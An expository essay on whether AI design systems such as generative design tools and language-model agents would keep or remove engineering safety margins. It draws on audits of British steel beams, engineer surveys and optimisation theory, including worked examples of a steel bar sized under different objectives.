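# Whether AI design systems would keep or remove engineering safety margins

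## Safety margins, AI design systems and the two predictions

A safety margin is capacity that a designer gives a structure, machine, chip or program beyond what it should need in use. As early as 1729, the French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor advised builders to thicken walls by a quarter to allow for unknowns, according to *Margins in design* (2023), a research review by Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues. Examples in chips and software include spare time in each clock cycle and checks for inputs that should never occur.

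Computers have long helped engineers check designs. Newer AI systems propose the designs themselves, and it is not yet clear whether they will keep safety margins or remove them. A system might keep the margins because it learned from human designs or has to follow the rules that govern them. It might also remove them, since the extra strength adds weight and cost and is not needed most of the time.

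### Two ratios

The factor of safety is the load a part can carry divided by the load its designer expects it to carry. The utilisation ratio is the share of its permitted capacity that a part uses. The permitted capacity comes from a design code, a published technical standard that sets minimum loads, strengths and factors for a class of structures.

Suppose a steel hanger is meant to carry 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes, and would break at 200. Its factor of safety is 2. If the design code requires a factor of 1.5, the permitted load is 200 ÷ 1.5, or about 133 kilonewtons, and the utilisation ratio is 100 ÷ 133, or 0.75. At a ratio of 1.0 the hanger would only just pass. A designer could therefore make it thinner, so that it would break at 150 kilonewtons, and it would still meet the code with a factor of safety of 1.5.

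A real part has a ratio for each way it could fall short. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, calculated ratios for each steel beam they studied, using criteria such as bending, shear, buckling and sag, and took the highest as the governing ratio. A beam that sags almost as far as the code allows may still have considerable spare strength.

### What the extra capacity is for

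*Safe Design* (2006), by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, gives the standard list of what engineers use safety factors to compensate for: higher loads or worse material than they foresaw, imperfect theory of how a part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Statistics can describe variation in loads and material strengths up to a point. But test data often cannot distinguish between plausible probability distributions, and distributions that agree about ordinary values can differ greatly about the extreme values at which parts break. Errors of theory and arithmetic are harder still to account for, because a calculation cannot easily correct for the chance that it is itself wrong.

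Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at more than a billion dollars for each life they would save, so by that calculation the ship should sail without them. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

Not all engineers accept so broad a list. Drawing on long careers at NASA, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen argue in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that the aerospace factor covers loads above the greatest load the designers planned for, the bending that such loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the stress analysis assumed. They deny that it covers mistakes in the analysis, variation in materials or faults in manufacture. They call it luck if the spare strength saves a part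 with a misdrilled hole. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors a case against* similarly argues that human error causes most structural failures and that safety factors do not cover it.

Part of this dispute is about what engineers may count on spare strength to do, rather than what it can do. NASA's engineers do not want anyone to use the safety factor to excuse a sloppy analysis. But the extra metal sometimes protects against problems it was not added to address. Any designer, human or automated, who values a margin only for its listed purposes would overlook this benefit.

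### Required, valued and unstated margin

Margins also differ in why they stay in a design. Required margin is extra capacity included to meet a rule or specification. For large aircraft in the United States, section 25.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a factor of 1.5 on the greatest loads expected in service. Zipay and his co-authors point out that this requirement has the force of law, so a design that doesn't meet it is not allowed to fly, however good it is otherwise.

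Valued margin is extra capacity that no rule requires but that the designer's objective rewards, for instance by counting the cost of failure. In *PhyCAD*, for example, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs that generate mechanical parts. Their training method ranks the parts that pass every check on three equally weighted measures: lightness, spare capacity against the stress limit, and spare capacity against the limit on movement. Credit for spare capacity stops at 10%, so up to that cap the training favours some margin that the brief does not require. Once a part reaches the cap on both limits, more material can only lower its rank.

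Unstated margin is extra capacity that no rule requires and the objective does not reward. Much of the surplus steel in buildings is unstated margin. Labour costs more than steel in many countries, so engineers save labour by using a few standard sizes throughout a structure, a practice called rationalisation. As a side effect, many parts are larger and stronger than they need to be. Moynihan and Allwood found that beams in 23 British building designs used on average less than half of their capacity, and they regard the extra steel as surplus that adds nothing to safety.

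Unstated margins can still be deliberate. Brahma and colleagues divide margins by intention. Engineers add some deliberately, to satisfy a regulator or to leave room for a later upgrade, while others arise unintentionally from off-the-shelf parts, reused components or general caution. An engineer may deliberately leave room for a heavier engine and never write it into the specification. A colleague who knows the history will understand why the extra capacity is there, but the problem given to a piece of software won't include the reason.

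Whether AI design systems would keep or remove a safety margin may well depend on which of these kinds it is. A required margin is protected as long as somebody checks for it. A valued margin lasts as long as the reward for it outweighs what is given up to keep it. An unstated margin survives only out of habit, or because nobody has found it worth the trouble to remove.

### The kinds of AI design system

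Topology optimisation is an algorithm that calculates where to put material within a given space to meet a goal such as least weight. It relies on finite-element analysis, which calculates stress and movement by dividing a part into many small pieces. The algorithm removes pieces that carry little stress, recalculates and repeats. Generative design is software that produces many candidate shapes from stated loads, limits and goals, usually using topology optimisation. The engineer can include a safety margin among those limits. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, McClelland's account of the method at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, lists a minimum factor of safety among the possible inputs, alongside the desired mass, the loads and the manufacturing process.

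Other systems learn to reproduce human drawings, a method called imitation learning. Much of this work concerns shear walls, the stiff walls that brace a building against earthquakes. StructGAN, which *Generative AIBIM* (2023) treats as the leading example, generates the wall layout as an image. One neural network draws layouts while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves the drawings. *Constructing a personalized AI assistant for shear wall layout using Stable Diffusion* (2023) uses a general image generator for the same task. If a system learns only from drawings, any safety margin in its output has to come from those drawings.

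A design agent is a language-model system that proposes a design and revises it after receiving the results of checks. Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, split the work among four agents. One plans the part, another writes the code for its geometry, a third inspects the shape, and the last runs a finite-element analysis and reports whether the factor of safety lies between 2 and 5. The agents get at most ten rounds to reach that range with as little material as possible.

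Such agents can still fail at the basic task. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) had agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 design whole assemblies, and none of 400 first attempts met every requirement. Stronger models have come out since, but the result is still a reason to be careful about inferring motives from designs, because a part with too little margin may show only that the system could not do the job.

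Berger and colleagues used commercial language models without further training. Cui and colleagues first trained a model to imitate about 110,000 existing part programs, then applied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the measured results of its outputs. They had the model write several candidates for each brief, ran every candidate through geometric and finite-element checks, and adjusted the model to make the better candidates more likely. The finished model writes a part in one pass, with no simulation to correct it, so any tendency to leave or reduce margin must already be in the model. Because it was trained both by imitation and on measured results, it is hard to assign to either side of the argument that follows.

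### Keep or remove

One prediction is that AI design systems will keep good-enough targets and their margins. A generator trained on thousands of human layouts can reproduce their generous sizes without any record of why the sizes were generous. Language models are trained on textbooks and worked examples full of safety factors. Where a design code applies, a design must meet the code's factor to pass, however hard the software searches. The goals people set for these systems also tend to follow human custom. For example, Berger and colleagues chose a range of 2 to 5 from a standard mechanical engineering textbook.

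Safety margins may also depend on when designers stop searching. In the 1950s, the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for a common way of making decisions, in which the decision-maker sets an acceptable level, considers options as they turn up, and takes the first one that reaches it. An optimiser would keep comparing until no better option remained. Much engineering looks more like satisficing, because engineers' time is expensive and a design that works is enough. An AI system that has learned from such work, or that has an acceptable range to hit and a limited number of tries, might stop in the same way and leave any excess capacity in the product.

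The contrary prediction is that any pressure towards lighter, cheaper or faster designs will treat unused capacity as waste. Here the argument begins with the objective. In simplified form, the problem that Cui and colleagues set is:

minimise *m*, subject to σ ≤ σ_max and δ ≤ δ_max

where *m* is the mass of the part, σ its stress and δ its greatest movement under load. Spare strength appears in this statement only as mass, which is the thing to minimise. Any search that finds a lighter part within the limits should prefer it, and the same goes for cost or running time in place of mass. The actual training reward in *PhyCAD* departs from the bare problem, since it gives credit for margin up to the 10% cap. On this view explicit credit of that sort is what a margin needs in order to survive.

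An AI system that learns from human designs might not keep today's margins either, because engineers are themselves under pressure to reduce them. In *Best practice for designing low embodied carbon steel buildings*, Balan, Brown and colleagues tell structural engineers to bring utilisation as close to 1.0 as they can and to make no allowance for undefined future uses, in order to cut carbon emissions from making steel. A model that learned from buildings designed on that advice would pick up thinner margins even without an optimiser.

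Removing surplus capacity is not necessarily bad. If Moynihan and Allwood are right about rationalisation, it saves steel and cuts emissions without reducing safety. But it could be dangerous where capacity beyond the requirements was also compensating for an error or a hazard that nobody had listed.

Both predictions can be true at once, for different systems or different margins. They hardly differ on margins that are required and enforced by a working check, so a design that meets its required safety factor of 1.5 is poor evidence for either. They differ most on unstated margins, so the most informative designs are those where the system was free to cut such a margin and had something to gain by doing so.

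Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have their own reason to ask whether AI design systems would keep safety margins. Many of them fear strong optimisation because no written objective covers everything people care about, and a system that pushes hard on the objective may sacrifice whatever it omits. Unstated margin is a modest, measurable example. If AI systems can do difficult engineering by satisficing, which means stopping at a design that is good enough, strong optimisation may be avoidable in other difficult work too. That would seem less likely if capable design systems reliably remove what nobody specified. Margins are an imperfect measure of satisficing, because satisficing describes how a search ends and margin is a property of the resulting design. A satisficer could accept a part with a utilisation ratio of exactly 1.0, and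 a strong optimiser will leave plenty of margin if its objective rewards it.

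## How much unused capacity human engineers leave, and why

Some of the best evidence on the margins an AI system could copy from human designs comes from steel-framed buildings in Britain. Researchers have recalculated the utilisation of thousands of beams and asked engineers how they choose sizes.

### Two audits of steel beams

Moynihan and Allwood obtained design data for 12,787 beams from three leading British consultancies. They chose ordinary buildings, mainly schools, offices and housing, and left out unusual shapes and very long spans. They discarded the beams they could not assess, which left 10,130. They then interviewed a structural engineer about each building to find out what else had influenced the beam sizes.

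The mean utilisation ratio was 0.40. Weighted by length it was 0.48, and by mass 0.54, because short, light beams tended to have the most unused capacity. The figure by mass implies that up to 46% of the steel in the beams was unnecessary under the design codes. In an average building, 39% of the beams had a ratio of 0.2 or less and only 18% were above 0.8. Most of the engineers were surprised that the averages were so low.

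Some of the slack is unavoidable because steel beams come in catalogue sizes. Each size has on average 85% of the capacity of the next one up, so Moynihan and Allwood estimate that an engineer who always picked the smallest adequate beam would use about 90% of capacity on average. One office building in their study reached 90%, though it contributed only 35 beams. Its engineer reported having time to design it thoroughly and no late changes.

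The true mean is probably somewhat higher than 0.40. Moynihan and Allwood excluded every beam with a ratio above 1.0, assuming that engineers later replaced it with a stronger one. These beams made up most of the 2,657 they excluded. If 1,500 of the replacements had a ratio of 0.9, for example, the mean would rise by 0.06 or 0.07. Moynihan and Allwood also did not check vibration, which the engineers said had determined beam sizes in large areas of three buildings and small areas of six more. But those three buildings had above-average utilisation by mass, so vibration is unlikely to explain the low figures.

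A second audit, which Allwood also co-wrote, did include vibration. In *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases*, Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues (2018) recalculated the beams on one floor of each of 27 British buildings. They multiplied each beam's mass by the unused share of its capacity, so a 100-kilogram beam using 70% of its capacity counted as 30 kilograms of unused steel. On that measure, 36% of the steel was unused, compared with 46% in the earlier study.

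Both percentages are calculated as if strength were proportional to mass. Moynihan and Allwood acknowledge that it isn't, since a deeper beam can have twice the bending capacity without weighing twice as much. Halving a beam's capacity may therefore save less than half its steel.

### Rationalisation or caution

Moynihan and Allwood's main explanation is rationalisation, in which an engineer sizes the most heavily loaded beam and then uses the same size where the loads are lighter. They cite an estimate that the ratio of fabrication labour costs to material costs in Britain rose from 1 in 1960 to 2.88 in 1990, which made it worthwhile to use more steel to save labour. The designs fit this explanation. The five most common sizes made up about three-quarters of the beams in a typical building, and neighbouring beams of the same size often used very different shares of their capacity. Engineers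 also said they repeated sizes to buy in bulk and to avoid mix-ups on site.

Rationalisation on this scale may not save money. Earlier writers estimated that the extra weight cancels the savings once it reaches 5–10% or 20%, but they justified neither figure. Moynihan and Allwood think engineers are adding almost 40%.

Dunant and colleagues reject rationalisation as the cause of the unused capacity. They reasoned that rationalisation should waste more steel in irregular buildings, where one size suits fewer of the beams. They measured regularity in four ways, including the share of steel in the five most common sizes and how far a computer could compress the list of beams, since a repetitive list compresses well. None of the measures correlated with utilisation, and neither did the building's price per square metre. Fabricators told them that the discount for buying similar beams was small.

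They found a peak in the ratios at about 0.8 and a sharp drop above it. They attribute this to defensive design, in which engineers keep some capacity back in case the requirements change during the project.

The case against rationalisation is weaker than it looks, because all four measures describe the sizes engineers chose and give little information about the layouts those sizes were for. A building may have few beam sizes because its beams all needed similar strength, which would raise utilisation, or because an engineer gave one size to beams with different needs, which would lower it. Across the 27 buildings, these two effects could cancel out.

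A ceiling of 0.8 can account for at most 20 of the 36 percentage points of unused steel. Dunant and colleagues attribute another 9 to edge beams and to beams that frame lift shafts or tie columns together, where stability or the façade often dictates the size. That leaves at least 7 points for other causes. Dunant and colleagues also suggest that engineers often give edge beams the same section as the more heavily loaded beams inside, which is a form of rationalisation.

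In *Rationalisation versus optimisation*, Poole (2020) combines the two explanations. Caution keeps the highest ratios near 0.8, and rationalisation lowers the average to about 0.6. The combination seems to fit the audits better than either cause alone.

### Early evidence on design software

Dunant and colleagues also compared buildings by how engineers had chosen the beams. In 11 of them, engineers had used a computer model of the whole frame, which can select the best beam for each position. The mean ratio was 0.76 in these buildings and 0.64 in the others, where engineers had worked with pen and paper or the method was unknown. Average spare capacity was therefore a third smaller with software, at 0.24 rather than 0.36. The second decimal place is doubtful, because Dunant and colleagues call the same two figures means in one passage and medians in another, and give 0.7 and 0.8 in their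 conclusion.

Software may have reduced unused capacity, but building type, age, height or the habits of particular design teams could account for some or all of the difference between the two groups. All 11 software cases were educational buildings of two to four storeys, dated between 2012 and 2018. Of the other 16, 12 were commercial, and the group included designs from as early as 2001 and one building of 17 storeys.

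The software cases reached only 0.76. Dunant and colleagues point out that choosing the lightest adequate beams for a fixed layout is a solved problem, and changing a beam in a computer model takes very little time. They infer that the remaining unused capacity partly reflects what the designers were aiming for.

*Minimising energy in construction*, by Orr, Drewniok and colleagues, gives the example of an engineer who sets the maximum utilisation in the design software to 0.8. The program then enforces this precaution like any other limit, so the margin remains until somebody changes the setting, even though no design code requires it.

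Competition may also reduce unused capacity. The most common ratio was 0.64 in preliminary designs, compared with about 0.8 across all the data, and Dunant and colleagues conclude that most optimisation happens as firms prepare their bids. However, only two of the 27 buildings were at the preliminary stage, and nobody tracked any building from one stage to the next.

### What engineers say about their margins

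The survey by Orr and colleagues was part of a research project called Minimising Energy in Construction (MEICON). They emailed about 3,000 people and received 129 replies, 74% of them from Britain. People willing to answer 36 questions about efficient use of materials may well care more about it than their colleagues do.

In one question, 118 engineers said what resistance they would choose for a beam that had to resist a bending moment of 200 kilonewton-metres, with the design code's safety factors already included. The beam was to be specially fabricated, so there was no need to round up to a catalogue size. Eighty-two chose more than 200, 29 chose exactly 200 and seven chose less. Excluding those seven, the average was 224, which corresponds to a utilisation ratio of 0.89.

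So engineers add only a modest amount of spare capacity when they consider one beam on its own. Most of the slack in the audits probably comes from how they design many beams at once. Another question showed a floor plan with many beams of different spans and asked how many sets of calculations the engineer would do to size them. The median answer was 10, and 60% of those who explained their answer said they would group or rationalise the beams.

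Orr and colleagues also asked for the main reason a part would have more resistance than it needs. The most common answer, from 30%, was that the span, loading or layout might change before construction. Another 17% said that the building might change use later. Both are reasons to leave a margin deliberately, while the 19% who liked some spare capacity "just in case" were describing something closer to habit. Only 12 of the 126 who answered said they were uncomfortable with a part that just met its requirement. Rationalisation was not among the listed answers, so this question cannot show how much it matters compared with caution.

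Once a building is finished, any unused margin that was kept for changes before construction is surplus. Dunant and colleagues say someone should measure how often defensive design prevents a redesign, which neither the audits nor the survey did.

The engineers disagreed widely, and some contradicted themselves. While 55% agreed that utilisation in their designs was normally close to 1.0, 52% said that their parts never or almost never had exactly the resistance they needed. The median minimum they suggested for average utilisation in a design code was 0.80, but about a fifth suggested 0.5 or less. Their design loads for the floor of a city-centre office ranged from 1 to 10 kilonewtons per square metre, or roughly 100 to 1,000 kilograms per square metre.

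The disagreement about floor loads matters because a utilisation ratio doesn't show it. Two beams can both have a ratio of 0.8 even though one engineer assumed twice the load the other did. An AI system trained on both would learn different levels of caution from designs with the same ratio.

### The low-carbon case for full utilisation

Since about 2020, many British engineers have come to see unused steel as a cause of avoidable carbon emissions. The Institution of Structural Engineers, their professional body, advises them to target 100% utilisation in every part and to rely only on the safety factors in the codes, rather than choosing the next size up just in case. It also advises them to leave rationalisation (using fewer different sizes) to contractors and fabricators, who know their own costs.

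A gentler approach is to reduce the margin as a project becomes more certain. According to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Lean design 10 things to do now*, the consultancy Buro Happold gives its engineers minimum utilisation ratios that change as the project progresses.

Balan and colleagues, who also recommend ratios close to 1.0, argue that this does not compromise the required reliability, because the codes already multiply the expected loads by safety factors and real loads should never exceed the expected loads. Measurements of offices give this some support. Gillott, Davison and Densley Tingley (2025), in *Reserve capacity and vertical extension potential in steel framed buildings*, cite an average design load of 4.63 kilonewtons per square metre across 95 buildings, against an average of 0.63 in 13 studies of actual loads. Even a fully utilised floor beam will usually carry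 much less than its design load.

Poole adds that spare capacity can encourage carelessness, because contractors who know it is there are under less pressure to get things right. He also re-examined a long-span building finished in 2019, which contained 2,500 tonnes of primary steelwork and had an average utilisation of 0.56. He estimated that a less rationalised design would have used 34% less steel, or about 900 tonnes. The steelwork contractor thought the change would have had little effect on the construction schedule.

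The profession's position has changed little since. McFadyen and Brunton (2026), in *Low carbon starts at concept stage*, maintain that efficient engineering does not mean reducing safety margins.

This is right if safety means meeting the code, since beams with ratios of 0.5 and 1.0 both meet it. But the beam at 0.5 is safer because it could survive a larger mistake or a heavier load. The low-carbon argument is better understood as a claim that this extra safety is too small to justify the extra steel.

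Orr and colleagues note that the design loads and safety factors in the codes often rest more on long experience of building than on statistics. If the buildings behind that experience had as much spare steel as the ones in the audits, the spare steel may partly explain their safety record. Engineers who design every beam to a utilisation of 1.0 would then be relying on the codes more heavily than their predecessors did.

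They may also be cutting two margins at once. The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends persuading clients to accept an office floor load of 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre where 4 is common, and Balan and colleagues give similar advice. The code allows each change, but a beam designed for the lower load and then used to its full capacity loses both margins.

### Whether the spare steel protects anyone

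In *Structural safety when designing lean in the climate emergency* (The Structural Engineer, 2021), the Institution of Structural Engineers' safety panel agrees that unnecessary overdesign is misguided. Its members say that, in their experience of dangerous situations and near misses, exceeding the permitted stress by a few per cent is rarely the main cause of a failure.

The panel does not conclude that full utilisation is always safe. Several tower cranes have collapsed because the bolts at the bottom of the mast pulled out. Bigger bolts would have added very little carbon, and the panel thinks an engineer who had considered how the design might fail could have avoided such a sudden collapse. Surplus steel elsewhere in the cranes did not prevent the collapses. An average utilisation ratio for beams would not reveal such a weakness, because it leaves out the connections.

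The panel also cites American research that found most of the buildings examined were overdesigned, but 25% were significantly below strength. The article does not explain how the researchers tested them.

Rationalisation tends to put spare steel where it is least likely to be needed. The most heavily loaded beam in a group sets the size for the rest, so it has the smallest margin and the most lightly loaded beams have the largest. Moynihan and Allwood's floor plans show high utilisation ratios mostly in heavy beams towards the middle of buildings and low ratios in lighter beams near the edge. If someone overloaded a whole floor, the heavily used beams would generally reach their limit first, regardless of the spare capacity in neighbouring beams. An oversized beam might still absorb a local mistake, such as a heavy object in the wrong place.

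There is better evidence that spare capacity helps when a building changes. Even Balan and colleagues, who advise against designing for undefined future uses, report that owners commonly add storeys to existing buildings and that the old structure often has enough reserve to carry them. They argue that engineers cannot predict the future and can strengthen a steel frame later if necessary.

Gillott and colleagues estimated unused capacity by designing the columns for 11,252 hypothetical steel-framed offices, then reassessing them under 11 scenarios, each representing a different source of it. Columns designed as economically as the current European codes allow had an average of 10% unused capacity, compared with over 30% for conservative or defensive design. Converting an office to housing released more than 20%, because the codes assume lighter loads in homes. Depending on the scenario,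 between 9% and 89% of the buildings could take an extension without strengthening.

These modelled results assume that the foundations, bracing and column bases are adequate or are strengthened. The benefit is mainly economic and environmental, because an engineer would check the columns before adding a storey. Without the reserve, the owner would have to pay for strengthening or give up the plan.

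It is much harder to establish whether unstated margin has often saved lives. When spare strength absorbs an error, the beam stays up and people may never learn of the error. Investigators mostly study failures, where the margin was not enough. The safety panel's experience probably has the same bias, although it includes some near misses. The two audits compared beams with their calculated loads and did not follow any building in use. Real floor loads are so light that most of the surplus has probably never protected anyone, but this evidence cannot show which part did.

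### Other countries and industries

The two audits covered only British steel frames, and engineers may have less reason to rationalise where labour is cheaper. But there are signs of similar slack elsewhere. Poole cites an American report of 50% average utilisation in steel buildings. Moynihan and Allwood mention a study of six concrete residential buildings in Kuwait, some of which contained twice as much reinforcement as necessary. The study attributed this to poor design practice.

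Aircraft and spacecraft have much less unused capacity than buildings, because every extra kilogram burns more fuel or reduces payload. An AI system trained on aircraft structures would therefore have much less unstated margin to copy than one trained on British schools and offices. Poole contrasts buildings with aviation to explain why builders have so little financial reason to save material. On one of his recent projects, all the material cost about as much as the finished building would earn in a month.

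## What optimisation does to a margin, in theory

Much of the spare steel in British buildings remains because removing it would take an engineer's time. A computer can resize every beam in a frame in very little time, and optimisation theory predicts fairly precisely what should then happen to each kind of margin. A single steel bar illustrates most of these predictions.

### Least weight and the active constraint

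The bar hangs from a roof and has to carry 100 kilonewtons. Its steel can withstand a stress of 250 megapascals, or 250 newtons on each square millimetre of cross-section, and the design code requires a factor of safety of 1.5. For a given length, the lightest bar is the one with the smallest cross-section, so the problem is:

minimise *A*, subject to *fA* ≥ *nP*

where *A* is the cross-section, *f* the strength of the steel, *n* the required factor and *P* the expected load. The smallest *A* that satisfies the condition is 1.5 × 100,000 ÷ 250, or 600 square millimetres.

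The search must end at exactly 600 square millimetres because any thicker bar could be made slightly thinner, and so lighter, and still pass. At 600, removing any more material would break the rule. The strength requirement is then an active constraint, which means that the best design exactly meets it and that loosening it would change the design. If the code lowered its factor from 1.5 to 1.4, the optimiser would remove another 40 square millimetres.

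An engineer might fit a stock bar of 900 square millimetres instead, perhaps because the project already uses that size elsewhere. The stock bar can hold 225 kilonewtons, which gives it a safety factor of 2.25. The required factor is 1.5, and the margin above that is unstated. The optimiser keeps only the required margin.

Suppose someone hangs 180 kilonewtons from the roof by mistake. The optimised bar can hold only 150, so it fails. The stock bar holds, with 45 kilonewtons to spare.

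An unstated margin can survive optimisation by accident, because a part usually has to meet several limits and only one of them may determine its size. Suppose the bar is 3 metres long and must not stretch by more than 2 millimetres under its expected load. With steel of ordinary stiffness, it needs a cross-section of 750 square millimetres. It can then carry 187.5 kilonewtons, so it would survive the overload, although nobody asked for the extra strength. A catalogue can have the same effect. If it had no size between one that was too thin and the 900 bar, the optimiser, too, would have to choose the 900 bar.

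Accidental margin lasts only while the optimiser has no other way to meet the limit that causes it. If the software could also shorten the bar to 2.4 metres, a cross-section of 600 would satisfy both limits and the spare strength would disappear. The more features of a design a system can change, the less accidental margin it is likely to leave. This assumes that the software predicts strength correctly, which is difficult in itself, particularly for slender parts that can buckle.

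### What an objective leaves out

The bar illustrates a general point about AI. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

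In the bar problem, the objective omits the ability to survive a 180-kilonewton mistake, and the optimiser removes that ability because spare strength adds weight. The objective also omits the bar's colour, but the optimiser has no reason to choose an extreme colour, because no colour saves steel. Russell was right to say "often" and not "always", because a missing variable moves to an extreme when it competes with something the objective counts.

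Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalised this point. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. They prove that if the optimisation settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof closely resembles the argument about shaving the bar. If an uncounted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute, and get a higher score.

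They add that this outcome may not be a bad one. Their second theorem identifies when it must be bad. Roughly, the person's loss can become arbitrarily large if no world with an extreme amount of any attribute can still be good overall, and if the uncounted attribute has a low enough minimum. The second condition is the important one for safety margins, because a design code raises the minimum. The bar's safety factor can fall from 2.25 to 1.5, but no lower while somebody enforces the code. Without the code, minimising weight would lead to no bar at all.

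*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay on an online forum, disputes Russell's claim. It argues that a system would favour extreme values only if it knew its environment perfectly, and that a capable system unsure about the world would avoid irreversible steps and try to learn more first. A reader replied that Russell's claim follows from ordinary optimisation theory. The author accepted this for problems in which the system can try any values it likes, but not for a system acting in the real world, where it may be unable to undo a move.

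Sizing a bar on a computer is the first sort of problem, since the software can try a bar that is far too thin without hurting anyone. The irreversible step comes later, when a builder installs the bar. Uncertainty about the load would therefore lead the software to choose a thicker bar only if the calculation included that uncertainty and the consequences of being wrong.

### Putting failure into the objective

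Suppose there is no design code, but the designer counts failure as a cost. Each square millimetre of steel costs 1 unit and a failure costs 1,000,000. The load now varies around its average of 100 kilonewtons, following a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of 15. The designer's problem becomes:

minimise *A* + 1,000,000 × *p*(*A*)

where *p*(*A*) is the chance that the load exceeds the bar's capacity, which is 0.25*A* kilonewtons. Extra steel is worth buying for as long as one more square millimetre lowers the expected cost of failure by more than 1 unit. The two balance when

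1,000,000 × 0.25 × φ(*z*) ÷ 15 = 1

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and *z* is the number of standard deviations between the average load and the bar's capacity. The solution is a *z* of about 4.2, so the best bar can hold 100 + 4.2 × 15, or 163 kilonewtons. It needs about 652 square millimetres of steel and has a factor of safety of 1.63.

All of this is valued margin, and it is more than the code's factor of 1.5 would have required. The table compares four bars under the same assumptions. A designer who has underestimated how much the load varies chooses the thinnest, at 572 square millimetres.

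| Cross-section (mm²) | Factor of safety | Chance of failure | Steel plus expected cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 572 | 1.43 | about 1 in 480 | about 2,650 |
| 600 | 1.50 | about 1 in 2,300 | about 1,030 |
| 652 | 1.63 | about 1 in 75,000 | about 665 |
| 900 | 2.25 | practically zero | 900 |

The engineer's stock bar looked wasteful when the objective was least weight. When the objective includes the cost of failure, the stock bar is a better choice than the 600 bar, which only just meets the code. The stock bar uses 300 units more steel but avoids about 430 units of expected loss. Trimming it to 652 would save money, but trimming it further would add more expected loss than it saved in steel.

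Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in an example about a website that recommends content. The objective counted advertising revenue and engagement quality but left out content diversity and community well-being. Optimising it made things better overall at first, then worse. Moderate optimisation of an incomplete objective can therefore look like a success, and the early results are a poor guide to when further optimisation will start to do harm.

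If the designer wrongly believes that the standard deviation of the load is 10 kilonewtons when it is really 15, the same calculation gives a bar of about 572 square millimetres, with a factor of 1.43. The designer would put the bar's chance of failure at about 1 in 117,000, but the true chance is about 1 in 480, roughly 240 times as high. The search worked correctly, but the objective included no benefit from protecting against variation that the designer had left out.

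The best factor depends much more on the designer's estimate of the uncertainty than on the cost of failure. Making failure 100 times as expensive raises the factor only from 1.63 to 1.78. At the original cost of failure, the 900 bar would be optimal if the standard deviation were about 31 kilonewtons. With a standard deviation of 15, failure would have to cost more than 10¹⁷ units to justify the 900 bar.

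An optimiser therefore keeps the margin that its model of uncertainty justifies. To keep a sensible margin without a rule requiring one, an AI design system needs both a heavy penalty for collapse and a realistic model of how loads, materials and people vary.

### Designing to a failure probability

Some engineers would say that the least-weight problem was badly posed. According to *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, load and strength both vary, so the safety factor is a statistical distribution and no single value of it means much. The paper argues that the probability of failure should replace it, as the only rational measure of safety.

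The bar supports part of this criticism. With a factor of 1.5, its chance of failure is about 1 in 2,300 if the standard deviation of the load is 15 kilonewtons, but about 1 in 3.5 million, or roughly 1,500 times lower, if it is 10. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) objects to safety factors on similar grounds. It says they usually make designs too conservative, but an unsuitable value can also make designs unreliable, because a factor alone carries too little information about how the margin against failure varies. It recommends measures that also account for how badly a part fails.

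The usual alternative is reliability-based design optimisation, which replaces the safety factor with a limit on the probability of failure. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) gives the standard form, which in simplified notation is:

minimise *C*, subject to Prob[*g*ᵢ < 0] ≤ *P*ᵢ for every *i*

where *C* is the cost and each *g*ᵢ measures the spare capacity against one kind of failure, so a negative value means that the part has failed in that way. *P*ᵢ is the highest acceptable chance of that failure. If the limit for the bar is one in a million, it needs about 685 square millimetres, with a factor of 1.71.

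*A Novel Reliability-based Robust Design Multi-objective Optimization Formulation Applied in Chemical Engineering* (2020) reports that, in a test problem with two design variables, raising the target reliability increases the best design's cost and moves it further from the design that ignores uncertainty. In that sense, a reliability-based optimiser keeps a margin, and it can make that margin larger where there is more variation.

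*Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026), a study of two telecommunication satellites, compared including uncertainties in the optimisation with simply adding margins to the limits. The added margins worsened performance unnecessarily and did not guarantee in advance that the design would be reliable enough. But including the uncertainties made each step of the search take about 100 times as long, because the software had to evaluate 40 samples and build a new statistical approximation each time. A team short of time might well prefer a fixed margin.

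*Generative Reliability-Based Design Optimization Using In-Context Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model, rather than a conventional algorithm, to search for designs in a problem of this type. With either method, the probability limit also becomes an active constraint. If the limit is one in a million, a bar with a failure chance of one in two million is heavier than it has to be, and a good optimiser will thin it until it reaches the limit. Reliability-based design turns some of the old unstated margin into required margin, but the optimiser can still save weight by removing the rest.

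It also goes wrong if the designer assumes the wrong standard deviation. Robust optimisation deals with this by requiring a design to work across a range of assumptions. In *Structural reliability under uncertainty in moments* (2021), the exact distribution of the inputs is unknown, so the design must meet the failure limit even under the worst distribution in a specified set. The method assumes that small changes in the inputs have roughly proportional effects, and the paper leaves its extension to topology optimisation for later work.

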